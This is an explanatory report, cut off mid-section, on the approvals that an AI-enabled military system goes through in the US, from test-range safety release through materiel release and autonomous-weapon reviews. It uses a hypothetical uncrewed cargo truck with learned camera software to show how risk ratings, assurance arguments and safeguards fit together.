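# Decision points in fielding an AI-enabled system, from test-range safety release to certification for deployment

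## Approvals, risk and assurance arguments

An AI-enabled system is a vehicle, weapon, device or piece of software in which a learned or other AI-based component affects what the system does. Officials approve such a system several times before it reaches general use. The scope of these approvals may widen from one morning on a closed test range to use by every unit that will own the system, wherever those units plan to use it. Early approvals in the US Army include the safety release, which the Army issues before soldiers test, train on or use equipment that it has not yet fielded. Certification for deployment comes later and means any formal finding that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use outside testing.

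An approval works much like a driver's licence, a comparison that Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) made in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. The licensing office considers the applicant's age, training and road test, then permits some kinds of driving and not others. A car licence, for example, does not cover buses. Granting a licence means that the office has enough assurance for the purpose at hand, not that the holder will never crash. A different purpose may need more assurance.

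### AI and autonomy

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from AI, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, and AI is one way the machine may carry it out. For example, a supply truck can drive a surveyed route autonomously by following hand-written rules, without any learning. A program that learned to mark possible cracks in photographs of a rotor blade, for a mechanic to inspect, has hardly any autonomy. Engineers choose whether to use AI, and if they change their minds halfway through development, testers may need different tests and instruments even though the task is the same.

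The department also distinguishes procedural AI from machine learning. Procedural AI consists of rules that people wrote and can read, as in an expert system or an old-fashioned grammar checker, and the department treats it as ordinary software for testing purposes. In machine learning, developers give a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it has acquired a procedure that nobody wrote. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task. Almost all the new difficulties for testers come from machine learning.

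Since 29 September 2026, US executive agencies have been under orders to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official non-statutory documents. The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to change documents already issued.

### Hazards, and who accepts the risk

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, an event that causes death, injury or damage. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. The definition comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety. Under the current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), engineers eliminate hazards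 where they can and minimise the risk of the rest.

To rate a risk, engineers pick a severity category and a probability level and read off the cell where the two meet:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
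| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose an uncrewed cargo truck uses camera software trained to recognise people. One hazard is that the software fails to detect a soldier in the moving truck's path. The mishap would be a fatal collision, so the severity is catastrophic. If the engineers judge the probability to be occasional, the rating is High. They then limit the truck's speed and add a separate radar that applies the brakes when anything solid is close ahead. If they can show that a fatal collision is now remote, the rating drops to Serious, and if they can show that it is improbable, to Medium. The rating goes no lower unless they eliminate the hazard. Someone must then accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards.

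The risk's rating determines who must accept it. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the service's acquisition executive, its most senior buying official, accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, accepts Serious risks, and the program manager accepts Medium and Low ones. They must do so before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, so a risk to people needs acceptance before the first test with people nearby, not only before fielding. Test centres also have their own rules. At the US Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex (AEDC), a risk that the standard rates Medium or Low counts as Low, and the responsible squadron commander or director approves it. Staff there review such hazards every three years, and they reassess and re-accept the risk whenever someone modifies the system.

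The table's risk rating is only as reliable as the probability estimate behind it. Two teams could agree about the truck, the soldier and the collision and still choose different rows because one trusts the camera software more. Changing the estimate from occasional to improbable would lower the rating from High to Medium and move the decision from the service's acquisition executive down to the program manager. An optimistic estimate therefore lowers both the apparent risk and the rank of the person who signs for it. Whoever signs needs to know the engineers' reasons for their probability estimate.

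### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Engineers write an assurance case to justify a claim, which is a statement about the system that must hold. The case records the claim, the evidence and the assurance argument together so that others can review them. The evidence is what people have observed or established about the system, and the assurance argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

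Tate and colleagues give the example of a claim that a system "will not crash into obstacles". A claim this broad needs support from narrower ones, such as that the system can detect man-made structures during flight. The evidence may describe how the developers built the system, or it may show what the system does, through mathematical proof or test results.

Suppose a team flies a small reconnaissance drone 300 times without a collision, always over flat ground in a light wind. These flights are evidence that the drone will avoid obstacles in light winds over flat terrain, but only if the next flight uses the same software and the drone met some obstacles during the 300 flights. Over an empty field, it could hardly have hit anything. The flights provide almost no evidence about flying over a windy town if the drone is like the one Tate and colleagues describe, for which high wind is the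 main difficulty. Wind pushes that drone off its path and spoils its estimate of its own speed, which leads to collisions where there are trees, buildings or utility poles.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) identifies four things that any test fixes: the test article (the exact hardware and software version tested), the conditions, the points sampled within those conditions, and the measures. Evidence supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that each of the four matches real use. For the drone, these are the software version, the weather and terrain, the 300 specific routes, and the count of collisions. An assurance argument has to justify all four matches, and a sample size of 300 is not evidence for any of them.

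Missing reasoning is harder to spot than missing evidence, because a file with a requirement and a thick test report showing passes looks complete. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create only the appearance of assurance.

### Testing, evaluation and the decision

Testing, evaluation and approval are distinct activities, though people often conflate them in ordinary speech. Testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluators judge those data against stated criteria. The approving authority, who is typically outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

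In the drone example, the 300 flights are testing. An analyst who concludes from them that the drone avoids obstacles well enough in light winds has made an evaluation. A general who then lets units fly it has made a decision, and might have decided otherwise on the same evaluation. A general may have good reason to accept a known weakness when the need is urgent, or to reject a good system that costs too much.

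According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires autonomous weapons to pass one senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give their approval at the second review. These officials will not have watched the tests and depend on what others have written, which is a practical reason to make the assurance argument explicit.

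There are two main kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers and testers learn how a system behaves and whether it meets its specification. The results go to the designers, who can still change the design, and to the acquisition managers. In operational testing, typical users work with the system under realistic conditions. The truck might meet its required stopping distance in every developmental test and still do badly in operational tests because the drivers behind it find its braking so abrupt that they keep switching it off.

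Traditionally, the two kinds of testing came one after the other, with contractors' tests before them and further tests after acceptance. The Department of Defense now wants these stages to overlap so that testers learn earlier and developers can improve a system in shorter cycles. Overlapping stages make sense for software that changes every few weeks, but they also make it easier to lose track of which permission covers an activity, since the same soldiers may be testing a machine while getting used to owning it.

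### What a learned component changes

Every approval of an AI-enabled system has to account for a learned component whose behaviour nobody specified in full. With conventional software, a tester can compare the code people wrote with its intended purpose. The developers of the truck's camera software had a requirement (detect people) and a collection of images. How the software will respond to a soldier carrying a mattress depends on what it learned from those images, and may not be specified in any document. Gaps in the training data therefore matter as much as errors in code, and testers have to look for them.

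Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. If the truck's behaviour depended on just ten conditions, such as light, rain and slope, with five settings each, there would be 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten minutes a test, one truck running day and night would need about 186 years to cover them.

Engineers have always accepted numbers like these because they can interpolate for most physical machines. If the brakes stop the truck in 5 metres from 20 km/h and in 12 metres from 30 km/h, they will stop it somewhere in between from 25 km/h. Some machines do change behaviour abruptly, as aircraft do near the speed of sound, but engineers know from physics where to expect this. No such theory exists for most machine learning. The camera software may recognise a soldier at 20 metres and at 30 metres but miss him at 25 because of a shadow.

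The Department of Defense warns that unacceptable behaviour in AI models can occur intermittently throughout the range of conditions, including far from its edges. Standard test designs assume that the response varies smoothly between tested points, so they tend to make the system look more predictable than it is. The department's remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to look for the worst case by adversarial search, in which testers use each result to choose the next test. Mathematical methods can sometimes also bound a trained model's worst error.

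Large conventional programs also have more states than anyone can test, and they also fail in ways that surprise their developers. Tate and colleagues say that autonomy and learning made these existing difficulties worse but did not create them. The loss of interpolation is still a serious problem for anyone who has to give an approval, because interpolation used to justify a claim about general use from a modest number of tests.

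Retraining a model on new data may alter parameters throughout it. The result is a different system from the one tested, even if the truck, its name and its task are the same. It may be better on average but worse at something it used to do reliably. For weapons, the directive on autonomy requires fresh verification and testing of changes made after initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Some systems keep learning in service, and Tate and colleagues doubted that the test phase for these would ever end. Kapusta and colleagues likewise make any declaration of assurance depend on continued work to maintain it. Richard and colleagues argue that agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory, can become a different test article within a week without any declared change.

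### One machine, two claims

Suppose the truck is to drive a single course on a closed range one morning. The official who approves the test has to support the claim that nobody will be harmed during it. That claim hardly depends on how good the camera software is, because range staff can keep everyone out of the area and a controller can hold a switch that cuts the engine whatever the software commands. The official can therefore approve the test even on the assumption that the software will never detect a person.

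None of that is available to the official who certifies the truck for deployment. Soldiers will walk in front of it, at night and in the rain, and no one will clear the road first. The official must conclude that the truck, with its learned component, safeguards and users, is acceptably safe in places where nobody has tested it. A hundred safe mornings on the range may help little. If the range was empty each time, they provide no evidence of how the truck behaves around people, and the more effective the range staff's precautions were, the less the safe outcome depended on the software.

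The two officials are assessing the same system, and the second may have the first official's file. The question is why the second approval needs a different argument, and how much of the evidence for the first approval that argument can use.

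## The decision points from first test to fielding

Other people sign off on the truck after one official approves its range test and before another certifies it for deployment. In the US Army, a system like the truck goes through eight steps from paper design to mission. Two of them, the safety assessment report and the safety confirmation, are documents that inform approvals but do not permit anything. Programs often overlap or repeat these steps, and a small purchase of commercial equipment may skip several.

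| Decision point | Question | Who decides or signs | Main documents | What it concludes | What it does not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of formal development | Is the design worth developing, and is there a workable plan for making it safe? | The program's milestone decision authority | Requirements, test strategy, system safety management plan | The program may develop the system | That the system is safe or will work |
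| Safety assessment report | What hazards does the developer know of, and what would reduce them? | The developer | Design data, hazard analyses, the developer's own tests | A list of hazards, their risks and recommended precautions | That anyone independent agrees, or that soldiers may use the system |
| Safety release for a first live test | Can soldiers take part in this event safely? | Army Test and Evaluation Command | Safety assessment report, system description, plans for the test and for training | The event can go ahead within stated limits | That the system is safe elsewhere, or performs well |
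| Wider operating limits in later tests | Do the results so far support a harder test? | The same command, by amending the release | Earlier release, new results, record of changes to the system | The next event can go ahead within the new limits | That conditions beyond the new limits are safe |
| Safety release for operational testing | Can typical soldiers use the system in a realistic exercise? | The same command | Developmental test results, updated hazard analysis, training plan | The exercise can go ahead within stated limits | That the system will do well in the exercise |
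| Safety confirmation | Does the system meet its specified safety requirements? | The same command | Test results, hazard records | Findings on the requirements, and a classification of the remaining hazards | That the requirements covered every hazard, or that the Army should field the system |
| Materiel release | Is the system safe, suitable and supportable? | The materiel release authority, after a board reviews the file | Safety confirmation, risk acceptances, statements on reliability, software and training | The Army may issue the system for its intended use | That other uses or later versions are acceptable |
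| Commander's decision to use | Should this unit use the system for this task? | The unit's commander | Safety release or fielding documents, state of training, orders | The benefit justifies the risk on this occasion | That another unit should do the same |

### The Army's definitions

The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) is the Army's independent tester. An archived web page, ATEC's *Safety Verification*, gives definitions from the Army's safety regulation, AR 385-10:

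- A safety assessment report is the developer's formal summary of the safety data from design and development. In it the developer summarises the hazards, assesses the risk and recommends procedures or other corrective actions to bring the hazards down to an acceptable level.
- A safety release is a stand-alone document that a user or test organisation must have before troops train on, use or maintain the equipment. It "indicates the system is safe for use and maintenance by typical troops", describes the specific hazards, and sets operating limits and precautions. Its basis is test results, inspections and safety analyses.
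- A safety confirmation gives the developer the test agency's findings and conclusions, and "states whether the specified safety requirements are met". It may be a separate document or part of an evaluation report.

*Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (Werner, 2023) gives the usual description of materiel release as the process that certifies that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable before the Army issues it. Werner works at the Army's armaments engineering centre, which has to get weapons through this process.

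The archived definitions come from the August 2007 edition of AR 385-10, which the Army has since reissued. AR 770-3 has replaced AR 700-142, the materiel release regulation that ATEC cites. ATEC also cites the 2006 edition of AR 73-1, on testing, but a standards catalogue lists the U.S. Army's *Test and Evaluation Policy* (2018) as the current edition. The wording now in force may differ, so a program office should take its definitions from the current regulations. Safety releases and safety confirmations are still in use. Werner includes a safety confirmation in the file for materiel release, and Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, describes safety releases for soldiers trying out prototypes. Sumpter is technical director of the Army Evaluation Center, the part of ATEC that now writes the releases.

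### The first safety release

Under the 2007 regulation, a program needs a safety release "whenever Soldiers are involved in the event". A first drive with only civilian engineers on the range does not meet that condition and instead follows the test centre's own safety rules. The truck's first live test may therefore come well before its first safety release.

The safety assessment report also comes before the release, and people sometimes mistake it for an approval. The developer writes it, and knows the truck best but also wants the project to move forward. The Evaluation Center does its own work in addition to the report. According to Sumpter, its staff identify hazards, check through tests or analysis that the safeguards work, and determine the residual risk.

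A request for a release can begin with a phone call. ATEC's staff then want to know:

- what the system is, what its hazards are and how the program controls them
- how mature the equipment is, and whether it has had a release before
- which soldiers will use it, for what mission and after what training
- where they will use it, in what weather and on what terrain
- whether the Army's health specialists have assessed it.

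ATEC's examples of a system's characteristics are voltages, speed and weight, which are useful for the truck's motor and brakes but reveal almost nothing about its camera software. A careful requester would add the software version, the kinds of scenes in its training images, and the safeguards that would still work if the software failed. The process allows this, since ATEC considers a good description of the system and its use the most important thing to supply. If ATEC decides that it needs more tests before it can issue a release, the program has to pay for them, so the program has a reason to ask for an easier event.

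According to ATEC's own summary, a safety release covers a specific event at a specified time and place, under specified conditions. The phrase "safe for use and maintenance by typical troops" in its definition can be misread as a finding about the truck in general. Suppose ATEC releases the truck for a daytime test at 15 km/h, with every soldier at least 50 metres from the course and an engineer holding the engine cut-off. The finding that the truck is safe for typical troops applies only under those limits, so a briefing slide that reads "ATEC found the truck safe for troops" is misleading without them.

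### Wider limits, and testing by soldiers

ATEC can easily amend a release, and test programs usually grow this way. One amendment might let the truck drive at 30 km/h in its next event, and another might add driving at dusk in the event after that. Changes that look equally small on paper can require very different things of the AI. Raising the speed while everyone stays 50 metres away mostly requires evidence about brakes and stopping distances. Letting soldiers walk beside the truck at the old speed removes the distance that protected them, so their safety may depend on whether the camera software detects them. That change requires a different kind of evidence, even though the truck is moving more slowly.

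An operational test also needs a safety release before it starts, so the release has to be based on developmental testing and on the precautions for the exercise. The release only allows the exercise to go ahead, and the system may still do badly in it. People outside the test community sometimes mistake the start of an operational test for a sign that the system has passed something.

Precautions can also make the exercise less useful. Suppose the Army wants to know whether the truck can resupply a platoon at night, but the release allows driving only in daylight. The soldiers can run a safe exercise that does not answer the question. AR 385-10 requires the test agency to check whether it can meet the test's objectives within the limits of the release, so the agency should notice this problem. It could then gather more developmental evidence about night driving or accept a narrower objective,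 but it should not report the daylight exercise as a test of night resupply.

ATEC has recently loosened some of these rules. Releases used to name an expiry date, a unit and a location, as the regulation directed. Sumpter reports that ATEC now delegates the signature to the lowest level, waives some releases and can issue others with no expiry date. It also issues group releases, which let soldiers fly small, unarmed commercial drones from an approved list without a new release for each. The workload helps to explain the changes. The Evaluation Center wrote more than 50 releases for three experimentation events in Germany, Hawaii and Texas.

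An open-ended release is valid only while the hardware and software stay unchanged. For AI-enabled systems, this condition matters more than the lack of an expiry date. If the truck's developer retrains the camera software every month, the release may last only a month. Group releases work best for hazards that all the drones share, such as spinning blades and batteries that catch fire. They are a weaker basis for trusting learned obstacle avoidance, which may differ between two drones of the same size.

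ATEC keeps its releases in a repository that Army users can search. Sumpter advises unit safety managers to contact ATEC even after they find a release, because the system may have changed since it was issued.

### The safety confirmation, and equipment that a unit keeps

ATEC issues a safety confirmation after developmental testing, usually for a milestone decision, though it can do so at any time. The confirmation reports whether the system meets its requirements, so despite its name it can be unfavorable. The officials who run the program and approve fielding use it as evidence, but it does not itself authorize any action.

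Even a wholly favourable confirmation is limited by the requirements. Suppose the truck must stop for a standing adult 30 metres ahead, by day and by night, and it passes every test. If nobody wrote a requirement about soldiers lying down, ATEC can truthfully state that the truck meets its safety requirements even though the camera software misses most people on the ground. Conventional equipment can have the same gap, but a learned component makes it harder to close. ATEC also classifies residual hazards in the confirmation, so its evaluators can record the problem if they find it, but they may have to look beyond the listed requirements to do so.

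Under the archived AR 700-142, all equipment that a unit signs for on a hand receipt needs at least a safety release. If the unit will keep the equipment after a test, demonstration or training exercise, ATEC issues a safety confirmation "in lieu of a safety release". A program should confirm how AR 770-3 now words this rule.

The rule exists because limits written for a single event don't cover equipment that a unit keeps. Suppose a company borrows six trucks for a two-week exercise. A safety release suits this well, because it can specify the course, the dates and the people who will be present. If the company keeps the trucks, there is no end date, the test staff will go home, and the soldiers will eventually drive somewhere that nobody listed. The company then needs findings about the trucks themselves. The confirmation provides those findings, but it is not a materiel release, which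 covers much more than safety.

ATEC's open-ended releases have made this boundary less clear. A unit could now hold prototype trucks for months under a release with no expiry date, in what looks much like ownership. The older rule would depend on whether the unit was keeping the trucks, regardless of the date on the release. Before the exercise, program managers should settle whether the unit will keep the trucks, because soldiers may not want to return them afterward.

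For software changes, the same regulation required the program manager to determine with ATEC and the supporting safety office whether a change was likely to affect the safety of the whole system, and whether ATEC needed to amend its confirmation. A manager who describes retraining as a minor update may never consult them.

### Materiel release

Safety is one of three subjects in a materiel release. Werner lists the questions under each:

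- For safety, the reviewers ask whether the program has identified every hazard and either reduced it or had someone accept it, and whether the Evaluation Center has confirmed that the system is safe.
- For suitability, they ask whether the system meets its requirements, is reliable enough for its missions and has had its software and cyber security assessed.
- For supportability, they ask how the Army will maintain the software, who will train the users and whether the receiving units know that the system is coming.

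Therefore, a truck that never hits anyone can still fail. If the developer's contract ends and nobody else can update the camera software, the truck is not supportable. It may also be unsuitable if it stops for every bush.

Werner names 15 kinds of safety document, including the safety confirmation, but many apply only to certain equipment. The truck, for example, would not need the certificate for fuzes or the licence for nuclear materials. Once the Army has issued a system, units may use it only in its intended form and for its intended function, and Werner says that any other use would be cause for a new evaluation. A release for carrying cargo would not cover using the truck to carry wounded soldiers. The Army can also attach conditions to a release.

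None of the documents that Werner lists deals specifically with training data, though he says new methods are needed for analysing and certifying it. His centre drew up a plan of more than 100 activities to prepare the release process for AI. One product of this work was a "safety score" for software that sorts things into two classes. The score counts correct and incorrect answers of each kind and weights them by their consequences.

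Suppose two versions of the truck's camera software each examine 1,000 images and make 20 errors, so both are 98 per cent accurate. Version A misses 2 people and reports 18 who are not there, while version B misses 15 and reports 5. If each missed person adds 100 points to a score and each false alarm adds 1, version A scores 218 and version B scores 1,505, where lower is better. A materiel release board that saw only the accuracy figure would not know that version B is far more dangerous. The score depends on the choice of weights and on whether the 1,000 images resemble what the truck will encounter in use.

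Werner also argues that the materiel release process already presents an assurance case for the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and the ability to switch a system off. The release file does contain much of the necessary evidence, and reusing it would save programs from documenting it twice. But the documents still need an assurance argument to connect them, because a reliability statement, for example, may cover one version of the camera software while a risk acceptance covers another.

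### The commander's decision

A safety release or a materiel release lets a commander use a system but does not require it. Sumpter calls the safety release "a critical input to the unit commander's risk assessment". ATEC used to reduce risks as far as possible for peacetime learning. It now gives commanders two assessments of each hazard, one with the recommended safeguards and one without, so they can weigh the risk against what they want to learn.

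The release might rate the risk of the truck hitting a soldier as Medium at 10 km/h with an escort on foot, and as High without either precaution. A commander who wants to practise a fast convoy can see how much dropping the precautions would raise the risk, and might choose to keep soldiers off the road. This is more useful than a bare prohibition, but the commander has to understand that the High rating reflects doubts about the camera software, and that a careful driver in the vehicle behind would not remove them.

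The commander decides for one unit and one task, while acquisition officials remain responsible for accepting the system's residual risk. A commander's good experience with the truck is useful evidence, but it does not expand what anyone else is permitted to do with it.

### Senior reviews of autonomous weapons

The same eight points apply to an armed system. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires two further reviews for some autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not cover the cargo truck, but the truck might need both reviews if the Army fitted it with a gun that selected its own targets.

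The review before formal development falls to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Since there may be no working weapon yet, they examine the design and the plans. They must find that:

- the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force
- the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area that they intend, or else stop or ask the operator
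- the design minimises failures that could lead to unintended attacks or loss of control
- the program has adequate plans for realistic testing
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary. The officials now need results showing that the weapon, its controls and its users' training let people exercise the judgment that the design was meant to allow. Testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere with it. Trained operators must be able to understand what it is doing and have clear procedures for turning it off. Earlier approval to develop the weapon is weak evidence that it is ready to field, because a sound test plan can produce bad results.

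Neither review replaces ATEC's documents. A safety release for the armed truck would still have to cover soldiers near a moving vehicle with a loaded gun, and ATEC would write it, not the three senior officials.

Many weapons are exempt. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several defensive kinds, including operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles by attacking equipment. The gun on the truck could qualify if it fired only at incoming drones with an operator supervising, but not if it could also select and fire at people. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption had made an armed robot dog easier to develop. A weapon that may attack only equipment still depends on its AI to tell equipment from people.

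The deputy secretary of defense can waive a senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. Outsiders are unlikely to learn how often this happens. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Congress has since passed legislation on waiver notification. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI law, notes that the section also adds provisions on legal reviews to a law from the previous year.

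*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported the deadline, which fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The department does not seem to have announced a new edition by early December 2026, and nothing public suggests that it has suspended the January 2023 text. Anyone planning a program should check for a new edition before relying on the criteria above.

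A new edition could make the reviews lighter or change which systems need them. The memorandum called on the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", while Senator Ruben Gallego warned the department in a letter against shortening testing or reducing safeguards. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even if it is separate from the drone that strikes. Under that definition, a program that bought only targeting software could need both senior reviews. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours an update over a wholesale rewrite.

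### The legal review

All new US weapons, autonomous or not, need a legal review. Military lawyers decide whether the weapon and its intended use comply with the law of war and other legal obligations. For weapons that need senior review, a preliminary legal review comes before formal development and a completed one before fielding. ATEC assesses whether the weapon is safe for its own crew, and a favourable legal review does not establish that. The lawyers still rely on test results. If they approved the armed truck because tests showed that it could distinguish drones from people, those results might no longer hold once the model was retrained.

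The Pentagon is trying to speed up these reviews for weapons that defend against drones. Under a memorandum of 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This does not shorten the testing that produces the information. The memorandum also stops the services from repeating a weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The department's announcement, as printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits this to the same system, configuration and use case. For a weapon with learned software, the need for a new review will depend largely on whether officials treat retraining as a change of configuration. The Pentagon reissued the guidance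 in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so programs should work from the corrected text.

### The other services and the United Kingdom

The Navy and Air Force make similar decisions through different bodies. The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines the safety of weapons, and its air systems command issues interim flight clearances for testing and permanent ones for regular use. The Air Force has a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board for weapons and separate airworthiness approvals for aircraft. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence sets its rules for AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The November 2024 version requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website. JSP 936 is a defence-wide AI policy, not a certificate for a single system,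 so a British program still needs the ordinary safety approvals for its vehicle, aircraft or weapon.

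## The argument for a test-range safety release

A safety release supports a claim about one event. For the truck's first test with soldiers, the claim might be that version 4.2 of the truck can drive the east course on the morning of 12 May at a risk the Army accepts, provided that it goes no faster than 15 km/h, the eight named soldiers stay at least 50 metres away and an engineer holds the engine cut-off. If anyone changes the software, the course, the speed or the people, the claim changes and may need a different argument.

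The truck could drive into a ditch five times that morning without making the claim false.

The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) sets out a similar argument for experimental drones. This advisory standard helps commanders of US test ranges answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?" It divides that question into smaller ones: whether the range staff know the hazards and have ways to control them, what a crash on that particular range could hit, and whether any safeguards the test depends on will work. The standard covers only drones, but the same approach suits a truck or a gun.

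For an AI-enabled system the argument has six premises. The table pairs each with the information that ATEC requests before it issues a release.

| Premise | What ATEC asks about | What the truck's program might answer |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazards of the event, including any output the AI could produce | Hazards, maturity of the equipment, any health hazard report | A prototype whose software could steer, accelerate or release the brakes at any moment |
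| The harm that the system can physically reach has a known limit | Speed, weight and other characteristics; place, terrain and weather | A truck with a mechanical speed governor on a flat, fenced course |
| Independent safeguards stop the system within that limit | Control measures | A cut-off that stops the engine and applies the brakes whatever the software commands |
| The people exposed are few, known and trained | The soldiers' unit, their mission, their training, and how many systems they will use | Eight soldiers from one platoon, one truck, a morning's instruction |
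| The test article is the one described | System description, whether it is a prototype or a commercial product, earlier releases | Software version 4.2, which is newer than the version in the last release |
| An authority has accepted the residual risk | Not among the questions, because acceptance is a separate decision | The program manager has accepted a Medium risk |

ATEC's examples of hazards include radiation, electric shock and moving parts. They would not prompt a program to describe what its software might do, so the requester has to volunteer that information.

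### What each premise requires

Nobody can list everything that learned software might do. Engineers can instead assume that the AI may issue any command its connections allow, at the worst possible moment, so they need to list only what the software controls. For the truck, that is the steering, throttle and brakes, so the dangerous outputs are full throttle, a sharp turn, no braking, or some combination of these. The list is the same whether the cause is a shadow, a corrupted file or an enemy's signal. But it has to cover every connection, so if the software can also send route instructions to a second truck, the list must include that truck's movements too.

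The limit on harm has to hold under the same assumption. Suppose the engineer needs two seconds to react before the cut-off applies the brakes. At 15 km/h, the truck would travel about 8 metres before the brakes came on and another 3 while braking, which leaves soldiers 50 metres away well clear. But if the engine can push the truck to 60 km/h, those distances are about 33 and 48 metres, or 81 in all. A 15 km/h limit enforced by the AI software is therefore no use, because the software might fail to apply it. A mechanical governor set to 15 km/h would make the 50-metre separation adequate.

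The safeguards need their own evidence. The Range Commanders Council wants proof that a hardware safeguard meets a reliability standard, or that the team has tested it and will check it before or during the flight. For a software safeguard, such as a routine that flies a drone home when it loses its radio link, the council wants a software hazard analysis. Emergency procedures need reviewed and approved documentation. A safety release for the truck may therefore depend on a good deal of testing, mostly of the brakes, the governor and the cut-off.

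Keeping the number of people small limits how many a mishap could hurt, and knowing who they are lets range staff account for everyone before the truck moves. The council also expects the test team's skill and experience to match the difficulty of the test. Training protects people only if they have time to act on it. Teaching soldiers to stay behind a barrier makes them safer, but warning them that the truck may swerve helps little if they are standing two metres from its wheels.

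The premise about the test article is that the evidence in the file applies to the machine on the course. Brake tests on last year's truck are weak evidence about this year's if the new one carries an extra tonne of batteries. The test article may also be more than one vehicle. If a radar on one vehicle provides targeting data for a gun on another, the release has to describe both vehicles and the link between them.

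Last, someone with the authority must accept the remaining risk. Under the council's standard, a drone test should be no riskier than a test of a piloted aircraft. If a drone will fly over places where people live, the standard calls for fewer than one expected casualty per million flight hours. A range commander may accept more risk than the range normally allows when the mission justifies it, but must understand the extra risk and what the test will gain, and must record the decision, preferably before the flight. If the program manager accepts a Medium risk on the premise that the governor works, and it doesn't, the manager has accepted a risk that nobody assessed.

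### Why the release does not need proof that the AI works

The Army runs the test partly to find out how the camera software behaves. If ATEC first demanded proof that the software behaved well, the program would need the test results to get permission to run the test. The Range Commanders Council faced the same difficulty with experimental drones. It wrote its criteria mainly for them because they have no evidence from airworthiness certification.

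In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense accepts that testing may often have to begin before anyone fully understands all the safety issues, and that this makes the test harder to keep safe. The argument for a release therefore relies on the test's surroundings, rather than the AI, to keep the test safe.

A program can gather useful evidence from simulations and recorded images before anyone goes near a range. This evidence may show that the software isn't ready for a live test, or which situations to try first. But it doesn't remove the circle if an official relies on it to protect soldiers. The official would also have to show that the simulation resembles the range closely enough, and comparing the two is one of the reasons for testing live. When an empty course and a working cut-off already protect everyone, the official doesn't have to show this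 before the test.

By this reasoning, a team can start range tests without knowing how the AI will behave, but it must know how the safeguards will. The department warns against a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which a team waits for safety failures and then fixes them. If the truck drives at a dummy and the engineer stops it, the team learns about the camera software without anyone getting hurt. But if the truck hits a soldier because the cut-off had no radio signal behind a hill, the team has discovered a problem it should have found by driving the course with nobody there.

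### Hazards nobody thought of

The department also points out that proving safety means proving the absence of hazards, which is far harder than proving that one exists. A sceptic could therefore say that the premise about identified hazards is never true.

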